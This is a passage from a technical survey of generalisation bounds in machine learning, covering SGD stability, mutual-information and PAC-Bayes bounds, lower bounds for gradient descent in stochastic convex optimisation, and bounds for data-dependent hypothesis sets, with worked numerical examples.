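The first step holds because $h_S$ was trained without $z_i'$. The second holds because $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are drawn independently from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average. The swap turns the loss of a model on its own training example $z_i$ into the loss of a model on its own training example $z_i'$. Each remaining term compares two models whose training samples differ in one example.

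### How stable SGD is

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this to SGD. Their simplest result needs three conditions on the loss as a function of the weights. It must be convex, it must change by at most $L$ when the weights move by one unit, and its gradient must change by at most $\beta$. If no step size $\alpha_t$ exceeds $2/\beta$, then after $T$ steps

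$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}} \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

To prove it, we run SGD on $S$ and $S'$ from the same starting weights, picking examples in the same order. At each step, both runs use the same example with probability $1-1/n$. In that case, convexity and the limit on the step size ensure that the two weight vectors don't move further apart. With probability $1/n$ the examples differ. Each weight vector then moves by at most $\alpha_t L$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$. Adding up the expected growth gives an expected distance of at most $\frac{2L}{n}\sum_t\alpha_t$, and the expected difference in loss is at most $L$ times that.

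Logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1 meets the conditions with $L=1$ and $\beta=1/4$. With 60,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, each pass over the data adds 0.02 to the bound, so ten passes give 0.2. With a step size of $1/\sqrt n \approx 0.004$, ten passes give about 0.08. The bound applies to the gap between the training and expected logistic loss. Each misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the error rate on new data is at most 1.44 times the expected logistic loss. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, but at a fixed step size the amount each pass adds does not shrink as the sample grows.

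Weight decay removes the dependence on training time. With a penalty of $0.005\|w\|^2$ and the weights confined to a ball that must contain the best solution, the coefficient stays below about 0.004 on the same data however long SGD runs. With the penalty, every step pulls the two weight vectors closer together, which offsets the separation caused by the occasional step on different examples.

The losses of neural networks are not convex in the weights, and the argument becomes much weaker. One gradient step can then move two weight vectors apart by a factor of $1+\alpha_t\beta$, and these factors multiply over the run. Hardt and colleagues limit the growth by requiring step sizes of at most $c/t$ at step $t$. SGD usually takes many steps before it first picks the example on which the samples differ, and by then the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with $q$ standing for the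 product $\beta c$, they obtain

$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}} \le \frac{q+1}{q\,(n-1)}\,\big(2cL^2\,T^{q}\big)^{1/(q+1)}.$$

With $L=\beta=c=1$, ten passes over 60,000 examples give a bound of about 0.037. But the step sizes in that run add up to only about 14, whereas a constant step of 0.01 would add up to 6,000. If the gradient can change ten times faster ($\beta=10$), the bound rises to about 3.5.

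Another problem with uniform stability is that its coefficient covers every possible pair of samples, including samples with random labels, so it has the same value for an easy task and a hopeless one. No choice of step size can fix this. SGD could fit random labels in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, so its coefficient for the Inception network must be at least about 0.90. The same coefficient applies on the true labels, where the generalisation gap was far smaller. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) makes the same general criticism, that the definition counts every possible value of the data, however unlikely.

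### Stability bounds that hold with high probability

The proof above bounds the average gap over samples, but a practitioner has only one sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff's high-probability bound multiplies $\epsilon_{\text{stab}}$ by $\sqrt n$, so for a typical coefficient of $1/\sqrt n$ the product is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák improved the bound to order $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{stab}}} + 1/\sqrt n$ in 2018, and to one proportional to $\epsilon_{\text{stab}}$, apart from logarithmic factors, in 2019. Bousquet, Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy then reduced those factors and asked whether the remaining $\log n$ was necessary.

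Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it is not. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_{\mathcal{D}}(h_S)-\hat L_S(h_S)| \le O\left(\epsilon_{\text{stab}}\ln\frac1\delta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

At a fixed confidence level this is of order $\epsilon_{\text{stab}} + 1/\sqrt n$, and a matching lower bound rules out a better order for uniformly stable algorithms in general. However, the constants are still large. With 60,000 examples and $\epsilon_{\text{stab}} = 1/\sqrt n$, the explicit inequality gives a bound of about 1.1 at 95% confidence, which is too large to be useful.

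### The mutual-information bound

Stability compares the worst pair of samples. Daniel Russo and James Zou, and then Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky, replaced this with an average over the samples that the distribution actually produces. They measure dependence by mutual information, which is built from the relative entropy

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

This is zero if the distributions $Q$ and $P$ are identical, and it grows as $Q$ puts more weight on hypotheses that are unlikely under $P$. The mutual information $I(h_S;S)$ is the average, over samples, of the relative entropy between the distribution of trained models given that sample and their distribution over all samples. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, states the resulting bound for losses between $-1$ and 1:

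$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(h_S)-\hat L_S(h_S)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(h_S;S)}{n}}.$$

If training can return only $k$ different hypotheses, the mutual information is at most $\ln k$, so the mutual-information bound implies a version of the finite-class bound. For $k=1{,}000$ and 60,000 examples, this version gives 0.015. The mutual-information bound can be much smaller if training returns a few of the hypotheses nearly every time.

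At the other extreme, suppose the weights reveal the entire training sample. The mutual information is then $n$ times the entropy of a single example, so the $n$ cancels and the bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed conditional mutual information to limit how large this term can get. We draw $n$ pairs of examples, and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training sample. Conditional mutual information measures how much the trained model reveals about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all the pairs. It is at most $n\ln 2$, but the bound is still vacuous when it is close to that maximum.

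The bounds are most useful for algorithms that add noise. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every SGD step, has non-vacuous information-theoretic bounds on standard image tasks. For other algorithms we usually cannot calculate the mutual information, since it depends on the unknown data distribution. *The Method of Gaps* (Perlaza and Zou, 2024) derives exact formulas for the expected generalisation gap in terms of relative entropies, but presents them as a way to understand the gap, not as a shortcut for computing it.

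### The PAC-Bayes bound

David McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound from the late 1990s uses the same relative entropy but holds with high probability, and we can compute it from one sample. Choose a distribution $P$ over hypotheses before seeing the data, called the prior. After training, choose any other distribution $Q$, called the posterior, and make each prediction with a hypothesis drawn from $Q$. In a form with later, sharper constants, and for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $Q$ satisfies

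$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat L_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the average test error of the randomised predictor, and the first term on the right is its average training error. The relative entropy measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and the penalty increases with it. The logarithm accounts for the confidence level and is small. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.009 when the posterior equals the prior.

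For networks, a common choice is a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights $w_0$ and a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights $w$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The relative entropy is then $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If training moved the weights by a distance of 5, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a penalty of about 0.10, and noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives about 1.02. Without noise the penalty is infinite. The bound is therefore useful only if the network still fits the data with enough noise in its weights to keep the penalty small. Researchers have found non-vacuous bounds for some trained networks by optimising that noise. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the guarantee concerns the average hypothesis under $Q$, although variants exist for a single draw.

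The PAC-Bayes prior that minimises the relative entropy averaged over samples is the distribution of the algorithm's outputs over all samples, and this minimum equals the mutual information between the sample and the output. If the mutual information is large, no prior fixed before seeing the sample can make the PAC-Bayes penalty small on average, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

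### Where uniform convergence fails and SGD succeeds

Stochastic convex optimisation is a good test for all these methods, because theorists know exactly how well the best algorithms do. The learner chooses a weight vector $w$ in the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^d$. Each example defines a convex loss that changes by at most the distance $w$ moves. The goal is a small excess test error, which is the test error of the chosen $w$ minus the lowest test error in the ball.

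Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan proved that uniform convergence over the ball can fail here, but their example needed a dimension exponential in the number of examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, brought the dimension down to about six times the number of examples. He takes a collection $W$ of at least $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Each example is a random subset $V$ of $W$ that contains each vector with probability 1/2, and its loss is

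$$\ell(w; V) = \max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V}\, v\cdot w\Big\}.$$

If $n\le d/6$, then with probability above 1/2 some vector in $W$ is in none of the $n$ training subsets. Using that vector as the weights gives a loss of 1/2 on every training example, the lowest possible. A new subset contains the vector half the time, and the loss is then 1, so the vector's test error is 3/4. The zero vector has a loss of 1/2 on every example, so the excess test error is 1/4. With 10,000 examples in 60,000 dimensions, a model can therefore have the lowest possible training loss and still be far from the best. Feldman proves the same dependence on dimension for smooth losses and for losses that are quick to compute.

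SGD that uses each example once needs no such number of examples. Since each example is new, the expected gradient is the gradient of the test error. A step of size $\eta$ therefore reduces the squared distance to the best weights by $2\eta$ times the current excess test error, up to an added $\eta^2$. The initial squared distance is at most 1. Summing over $n$ steps and averaging the weights along the way gives an expected excess test error of at most

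$$\frac{1}{2\eta n} + \frac{\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{for } \eta = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 10,000 examples this is 0.01 in any dimension. The proof never compares training error with test error.

Training error and test error can be far apart. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) builds a convex problem in dimension of order $n^2$ on which one-pass SGD reaches nearly the lowest test error but leaves the training error a constant above its minimum. An earlier paper co-written by Koren called this benign underfitting. Because the training error is higher than the test error, the example rules out a small two-sided bound on the trained model's gap, but not a small one-sided bound on how far test error exceeds training error.

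Uniform stability does not explain SGD's success on these problems either. If the losses have kinks, two runs with nearly identical weights can get quite different gradients from the same example. Raef Bassily, Feldman, Cristóbal Guzmán and Kunal Talwar proved in 2020 that the stability coefficient is then of order $\eta\sqrt T + \eta T/n$ after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ examples. For one pass with $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$, this is of order 1, so the resulting generalisation bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

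### Full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent follows the gradient of the average training loss, so it reuses every training example at every step. It does not overfit on Feldman's problem when it starts at zero, because all of his losses are flat around zero and it never moves. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, found problems on which it does overfit. SGD needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach an excess test error of $\varepsilon$. After that many steps, gradient descent can still have an excess test error of constant size, and it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps to match SGD.

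*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to every method that uses the training data only through the average gradient, including methods with momentum, adaptive step sizes, added noise or a penalty fixed in advance. Such a method needs about $n^2$ steps, each using all $n$ examples, to reach an excess test error of order $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples, that is on the order of $10^{12}$ gradient evaluations, compared with $10^4$ for SGD.

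These constructions needed exponentially many dimensions, so they left open the possibility that gradient descent needs only slightly more data as the dimension grows. Schliserman and colleagues ruled this out by showing that gradient descent in $d$ dimensions can need at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. They place many copies of Feldman's construction in separate subspaces and add a term whose steep slope around the starting point moves the weights one copy at a time. Another term encodes the training sample in the weights, so later gradients, which depend on the weights, can point towards a vector that no training example contains.

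*The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) closed the remaining gap by showing that gradient descent can have excess test error of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$ when the step size is of order $1/\sqrt T$ and the number of steps $T$ is of order $n$. Up to logarithmic factors, no method that minimises the training error can do worse. The table shows the known rates for the worst convex problem in high dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms and capping the excess error at 1.

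| Method | Step size | Steps | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Gradient descent, usual settings | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n$ | $d/n + n^{-1/2}$ |
| Gradient descent, smaller steps | $n^{-3/4}$ | $n$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Gradient descent, small steps and long training | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |

The last two rows follow from stability, which gives the right rate for gradient descent here. The lower bounds concern rates, not the errors one would see in practice. The constant in Livni's theorem is about $7\times10^{-6}$, and the problems are constructed to make gradient descent fail.

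*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) gives a problem in dimension $6n$ on which, with probability at least 1/2, every model whose training error is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess test error of constant size. Feldman's problem had both good and bad minimisers, which left open whether a typical one is good. On Burla and Livni's problem, a randomly chosen model that fits the data closely would fail, as would gradient descent once $\eta T$ reaches order $n^{3/2}$. The algorithms that succeed on every problem, such as SGD and gradient descent with the settings in the last row, stop well short of the minimum training error.

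Uniform convergence over a smaller set can still give better guarantees than stability when the loss depends on the weights only through a linear prediction $w\cdot x$. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) shows that gradient descent with early stopping then needs only order $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, whereas it needs order $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps for general convex losses. The proof uses uniform convergence over a ball that depends on the data distribution. Uniform convergence over a fixed norm ball can guarantee learning only with order $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples.

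### Why information-theoretic bounds miss the rate

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, tested the mutual-information bounds on gradient descent in the stable setting, with $2n^2$ steps of size about $n^{-3/2}$. Stability proves that its generalisation gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$. In their problem each example is a string of $d$ random bits $z(i)$, with $d$ larger than $2^n$, and the loss is

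$$\ell(w;z) = \sum_{i=1}^d z(i)\,w(i)^2 + \lambda\, w\cdot z + \max\big\{0,\max_i w(i)\big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. Because $d$ is so large, at least $n^2$ positions have a zero in every training example, with high probability. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions by one full step and leaves the others close to zero. Anyone who reads the weights can therefore list the positions. An example outside the training sample almost certainly has a 1 in one of them, so the weights reveal which member of each pair went into training. The conditional mutual information is of order $n$ and the bound stays at constant size.

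Adding noise to the final weights is the standard remedy, but it fails here. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate moves the weights by about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The loss stays almost unchanged only if $\sigma$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, which is exponentially small in $n$ and far too small to hide the pattern. Larger noise hides the pattern but changes the loss by a constant. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, and that McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound fails on the same problem. Their result concerns one kind of noise and dimensions that grow exponentially with the sample size, so it does not contradict the non-vacuous bounds for particular networks.

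Livni's 2023 paper removes the restriction to gradient descent. Any algorithm that learns every convex problem at the optimal rate must, on some problem, have a mutual information of at least order $d/n^{7/2}$, up to logarithms, so the mutual-information bound grows with the dimension while the true error does not. In his hard case, each example is a vector $z$ with entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$, the loss is $\|w-z\|^2$, and the minimiser of the training error is the average of the training vectors. For some distribution of the examples, the mutual-information bound on this average is at least of order $\sqrt d/n$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$, this is about 1, before constants and logarithms.

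Both older methods give bounds for this problem that do not depend on the dimension. Replacing one example moves the average by at most $2/n$, and the loss changes by at most 4 per unit moved, so $\epsilon_{\text{stab}}$ is at most $8/n$, or 0.008 for 1,000 examples. Uniform convergence over the whole unit ball gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, because the only term in $\|w-z\|^2$ that involves both $w$ and $z$ is the linear term $w\cdot z$.

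## Hypothesis sets chosen from the training data

Every uniform convergence bound so far needs a hypothesis set chosen without looking at the sample. The grid of norm limits let us pick a set after training, but only from a list fixed beforehand. In practice, people often use the sample to choose the set itself. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, describe engineers who normalise the data, transform the features or select a regulariser using the same sample they then train on.

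Hypothesis sets that change with the sample are also useful because they avoid a limit on fixed sets, over which no two-sided bound can be smaller than $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$. A data-dependent set could contain only the models near the one that training returned and be far simpler than the output set. The bound then needs an extra term for the set's dependence on the data.

### A set with one member

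Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, $+1$ or $-1$, and no input occurs twice. The algorithm stores the training examples in a lookup table and predicts $+1$ on every other input. Its training error is 0 and its test error is 1/2.

Now let the data-dependent set be $H_S = \{h_S\}$, which contains only the trained model. Its Rademacher complexity is 0, as it is for any set with a single member. If the Rademacher bound applied to $H_S$, then with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence it would put the test error below 0.017, but the true test error is 0.5. The bound doesn't apply because the theorem assumes that the set is the same for every sample.

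### The step of the proof that fails

The usual proof of the Rademacher bound is called symmetrisation. It compares the training sample $S = (z_1,\dots,z_n)$ with an imaginary second sample $T = (z_1',\dots,z_n')$ from the same distribution, known as a ghost sample. For a fixed set $H$, the test error of $h$ is its average error on $T$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_S\sup_{h\in H}\big[L_{\mathcal D}(h)-\hat L_S(h)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{S,T}\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(h,z_i')-\ell(h,z_i)\big].$$

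Next, we exchange $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for some of the pairs. This flips the sign of those terms, but it doesn't change the average, because the two examples come independently from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign $\sigma_i$. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives at most twice the average Rademacher complexity of the losses. (From here on, the random signs multiply losses instead of $\pm1$ outputs, which halves the complexity and accounts for the factor of two.)

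If we replace $H$ by $H_S$, the ghost-sample step still works, because drawing $S$ fixes $H_S$ and $T$ is independent of it. Foster and colleagues check this in detail and credit the observation to Yoram Gat. The exchange of examples fails, because moving $z_i'$ into the training sample changes the sample that determines the set. Let $S^\sigma$ be the sample $S$ with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$ wherever $\sigma_i=-1$. After the exchange, the supremum runs over $H_{S^\sigma}$, which depends on the signs, whereas the complexity of $H_S$ uses signs that are independent of the set.

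With the lookup table, the example of each pair that is in the training sample has a loss of 0, and the other has an average loss of 1/2. The sign always makes the unseen example's loss count positively, so every term averages $+1/2$ and the terms do not cancel.

The proof also uses McDiarmid's inequality to turn the bound on the average into one that holds with high probability for a single sample. If replacing any one example changes a quantity by at most $c$, the quantity exceeds its average by more than $c\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For a fixed set and losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the largest gap in the set by at most $1/n$, so $c = 1/n$. When the set depends on the data, replacing one example can change the whole set, and $c$ can be as large as 1.

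### Luckiness

A simple fix is to take the union of $H_S$ over all possible samples, but this union can be very large. For the lookup table, it contains a model for every way of labelling any $n$ inputs. With the ghost sample $T$, we need only take the union over training samples that can be drawn from the examples in $S$ and $T$ together. Gat used this idea for two samples of equal size. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) extended VC theory in this way. It treats classifier design as choosing a class from the data and then minimising the training error within it.

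Another early approach started from structural risk minimisation, Vapnik's method of fixing a hierarchy of increasingly large classes in advance and balancing training error against class size. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, let the hierarchy depend on the data. Their luckiness function scores a hypothesis on the sample, and the standard example is the margin of a linear classifier. We can't guarantee a large margin before seeing the data, but observing one limits how many ways equally lucky classifiers could label a second sample.

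*Algorithmic Luckiness* (Herbrich and Williamson, 2002) made luckiness a property of the algorithm and the sample. In the proof, we draw $2n$ examples, train on the first $n$ and compare the model's errors on the two halves. Every order of the $2n$ examples is equally likely, so we can hold the examples fixed and find the fraction of orders in which the trained model does much better on the first half than on the second. A union bound is needed only over the models that the algorithm learns from the first half of some order.

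There are about $2^{2n}$ ways to choose the half, which is too many for a useful union bound. Herbrich and Williamson therefore count only the orders in which the first half is at least as lucky as the sample we actually have. They need a function $\omega$ such that, except with small probability, the number of distinct models in this count is at most $\omega$ of the observed luckiness. If that value is at most $2^d$ and the trained classifier makes no training errors, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

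$$L_{\mathcal D}(h_S) \le \frac2n\Big(d+\log_2\frac4\delta\Big).$$

One example is a compression scheme, an algorithm whose output we can rebuild from $k$ of the training examples. The luckiness is $-k$, and there are at most $(2en/k)^k$ distinct models, so $d = k\log_2(2en/k)$. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.04 for $k=100$ and 0.28 for $k=1{,}000$. The lookup table needs all its examples, so $k=n$ and the bound is about 4.9, which is correctly vacuous.

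Herbrich and Williamson also apply the theorem to the linear classifier with the largest margin. They show that a combination of a few training examples can replace its weight vector without misclassifying any training example. Fewer are needed when the margin is larger and when the data are more clustered. For inputs of length 1, the number needed is the smallest $k$ with $k \ge (r_k/\gamma^2)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin and $r_k$ is the radius at which $k$ balls cover the data. A ball of radius 1 covers any such inputs, so we can always take $r_k = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $k$ is then 625 and the bound is about 0.38. If 157 balls of radius 0.5 cover the data, $k$ falls to 157 and the bound to about 0.12.

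The margin theorem holds for any algorithm that returns a linear combination of the training inputs. That includes SGD started from zero on a linear classifier, but not Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each coordinate of the step separately. For deep networks, somebody would have to find a luckiness function and prove that it limits the count. Foster and colleagues say it is quite difficult to find suitable functions other than the margin and the VC dimension measured on the sample.

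### Hypothesis set stability

Foster and colleagues assume instead that the set changes little when one example changes. A family of sets $H_S$ is $\beta$-stable if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

$$\text{for every } h\in H_S \text{ there is an } h'\in H_{S'} \text{ with } |\ell(h,z)-\ell(h',z)|\le\beta \text{ for all } z.$$

A fixed hypothesis set has $\beta=0$. If the set contains only the model trained by a deterministic algorithm, set stability reduces to ordinary uniform stability. Sets between these two extremes are also possible, and enlarging a set can make it more stable but increases its complexity.

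Their main bound states that for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h\in H_S$ satisfies

$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\le\hat L_S(h)+2\,\mathfrak{R}^{\diamond}+(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

$$\mathfrak{R}^{\diamond}=\mathbb{E}_{S,T,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in H_{S^\sigma}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i')\Big].$$

The complexity $\mathfrak{R}^{\diamond}$ follows the symmetrisation proof but accounts for the step that fails by letting the set inside the supremum change with the signs. For the lookup table, an example with $\sigma_i=-1$ is in the training sample and has a loss of 0, while one with $\sigma_i=+1$ has an average loss of 1/2. The two signs are equally likely, so the complexity is 1/4, and twice that equals the lookup table's generalisation gap of 1/2.

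The last term comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one example changes one term of the training error, which changes the largest gap in the set by at most $1/n$. The set changes too, but each of its members has a counterpart in the new set whose test error and training error each differ by at most $\beta$. The largest gap therefore changes by at most $1/n+2\beta$ in total.

So $\beta$ must be of order $1/n$ for the term to stay small. With 60,000 examples and $\beta=1/n$, the term is 0.015 at 95% confidence. Hardt and colleagues' bound gives a stability coefficient of about 0.008 for one pass of SGD on a convex loss with steps of $1/\sqrt n$. Using this value for $\beta$ makes the term about 4.9. Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, can give a $\beta$ of order $1/n$. Foster and colleagues give two other bounds that allow a larger $\beta$,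 but these require all the models in a set to have similar losses on the training examples.

The definition is most useful when training has a stable stage followed by an unstable one. In distillation, for example, people train a large model and then pick a small model that imitates it. Let $H_S$ contain every small model whose predictions are within $\gamma$ of the large model's. Suppose replacing one training example changes the large model's predictions by at most a small amount. We can add that change to every small model, and if the family of small models contains the results, each small model in the old set has a nearby counterpart in the new one. The sets are then stable even if the choice of a small model from the set depends erratically on the data, a case that ordinary uniform stability doesn't cover.

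The same paper also covers bagging, which trains an algorithm on many random subsamples and averages the resulting predictors. The hypothesis set contains all weighted averages in which no predictor has too much weight. Each training example appears in only a small fraction of the subsamples, so it can affect only a small part of the average. The bound on the generalisation gap goes to zero as $n$ grows, however unstable the underlying algorithm is, provided that the subsample size grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$ and the number of subsamples grows faster than the subsample size.

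Deep learning presents two difficulties. First, the definition leaves out the algorithm's random choices, such as the order of the examples, although stability proofs for SGD depend on averaging over them. Foster and colleagues can allow for this randomness only if the sets are stable for nearly every fixed random seed. Second, the complexity $\mathfrak{R}^{\diamond}$ is impractical to compute. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that evaluating it means running the training algorithm on every mixed sample $S^\sigma$. For 60,000 examples, that is $2^{60{,}000}$ runs.

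### Algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity

Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, dropped the stability assumption. For a deterministic algorithm, or a random one with its random choices held fixed, they gather the models that training returns on all the mixed samples:

$$\hat H_{S,T}=\{h_{S^\sigma}:\sigma\in\{-1,+1\}^n\}.$$

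This finite set has at most $2^n$ members. Its Rademacher complexity limits the average gap of the trained model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\mathcal D}(h_S)-\hat L_S(h_S)\big]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{S,T}\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\hat H_{S,T})\big].$$

A standard argument begins by replacing the trained model with the worst member of a set. Sachs and colleagues first introduce the ghost sample and exchange the examples, which turns the trained model $h_S$ into $h_{S^\sigma}$, and then replace that model with the worst member of $\hat H_{S,T}$. This set contains the models for all sign patterns, so it doesn't depend on which signs we draw, and the ordinary definition of Rademacher complexity applies.

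The construction is similar to conditional mutual information, since both fix the pairs of examples and leave open which example in each pair is used for training. Foster and colleagues' framework gives a comparable result for single models, but with a larger set that contains the models trained on any $n$ of the $2n$ examples. Sachs and colleagues call their result strictly better but doubt that the improvement is large. In their analysis of SGD, using the larger set would introduce an extra factor of $\log n$.

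For the lookup table, the complexity of $\hat H_{S,T}$ is again 1/4, so the bound equals the true gap of 1/2. For a better algorithm the $2^n$ models must fall into a small number of groups with similar losses. If balls of radius $\epsilon$ around $N$ models cover $\hat H_{S,T}$, and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\hat H_{S,T})\le L\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}.$$

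$N$ is small for SGD on a smooth, strongly convex loss. Each step on the same example shrinks the distance between two weight vectors by a constant factor, so the early steps hardly affect the result. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and all weight vectors lie within a distance of 1 of one another. After 53 steps, two runs that used the same last 53 examples are at most 0.004 apart, whatever came before. Those examples allow at most $2^{53}$ combinations. With $L=1$ and 60,000 examples, the complexity is at most about 0.039 and the average gap at most about 0.08, for any number of parameters. Sachs and colleagues used their complexity to simplify the proof of an earlier bound of this kind.

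The losses of deep networks don't bring the weights closer together in this way, and computing the complexity directly would again take $2^n$ training runs. The high-probability version is also looser. McDiarmid's inequality can't be used when the algorithm is unstable, so Sachs and colleagues replace the average complexity with the largest over essentially all pairs of samples.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for random sets

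Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, base their bounds on the complexity of the set that training produced, without retraining or assuming stability. They treat the whole set $W$ as the algorithm's random output. For example, $W$ could contain all the weight vectors that one run of SGD visits. The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over sets, chosen before seeing the data, and the posterior $\rho_S$ is the distribution of sets that the algorithm produces from $S$.

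For losses between 0 and 1 and any $\lambda>0$ chosen in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim\rho_S}\Big[\sup_{w\in W}\big(L_{\mathcal D}(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big)\Big]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim\rho_S}\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(W)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{9\lambda}{8n}.$$

The proof does the symmetrisation under the prior. A set drawn from $\pi$ is independent of the sample, so the ordinary argument works, and the largest gap minus twice the complexity is at most zero on average. Replacing one example changes this difference by at most $3/n$, which keeps it close to its average and produces the last term. Switching from the prior to the posterior then adds a relative entropy term to the bound. Dupuis and colleagues first apply PAC-Bayes to the largest gap alone, but that bound contains the average complexity of sets drawn from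 the prior instead of the complexity of the set that training produced. They therefore subtract twice the complexity from the gap before applying PAC-Bayes.

With the best $\lambda$, the last two terms add up to $3\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. For a fixed set the relative entropy is zero, and this sum is 0.015 with 60,000 examples. A relative entropy of 1,000 raises it to 0.27. The complexity of the set is often small by comparison. A set of 10,000 weight vectors has a Rademacher complexity of at most about 0.018, so in this example almost all of the bound on the generalisation gap comes from the relative entropy.

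The one-member set is no longer a counterexample. Its complexity is still zero, but the lookup table's gap is 1/2, so the theorem implies that the relative entropy is at least about $n/18$ on nearly every sample, whatever prior we choose. For 60,000 examples, that is about 3,300.

Dupuis and colleagues also prove that, up to similar correction terms, the largest absolute gap in the set is on average at least half the set's Rademacher complexity. A complex set therefore contains models whose training and test errors differ, although the trained model need not be one of them.

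The relative entropy is difficult to compute. For a given sample, ordinary SGD can follow only finitely many paths, one for each order of the examples. A prior that spreads its probability smoothly over weight space gives each of these paths probability zero, so the relative entropy is infinite. As with single models, the prior that is best on average depends on the unknown data distribution.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics avoids the problem because it adds Gaussian noise to every step. Step $k$ has size $\eta_k$, gradient $g_k$ and noise of variance $2\eta_k/b$ in each direction. If the prior is the same noisy path without gradients, each step contributes $b\,\eta_k\|g_k\|^2/4$ to the relative entropy, on average over the noise. Dupuis and colleagues obtain a bound of this form for the largest generalisation gap along the path. The bound is weaker when there is less noise, because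 $b$ is larger.

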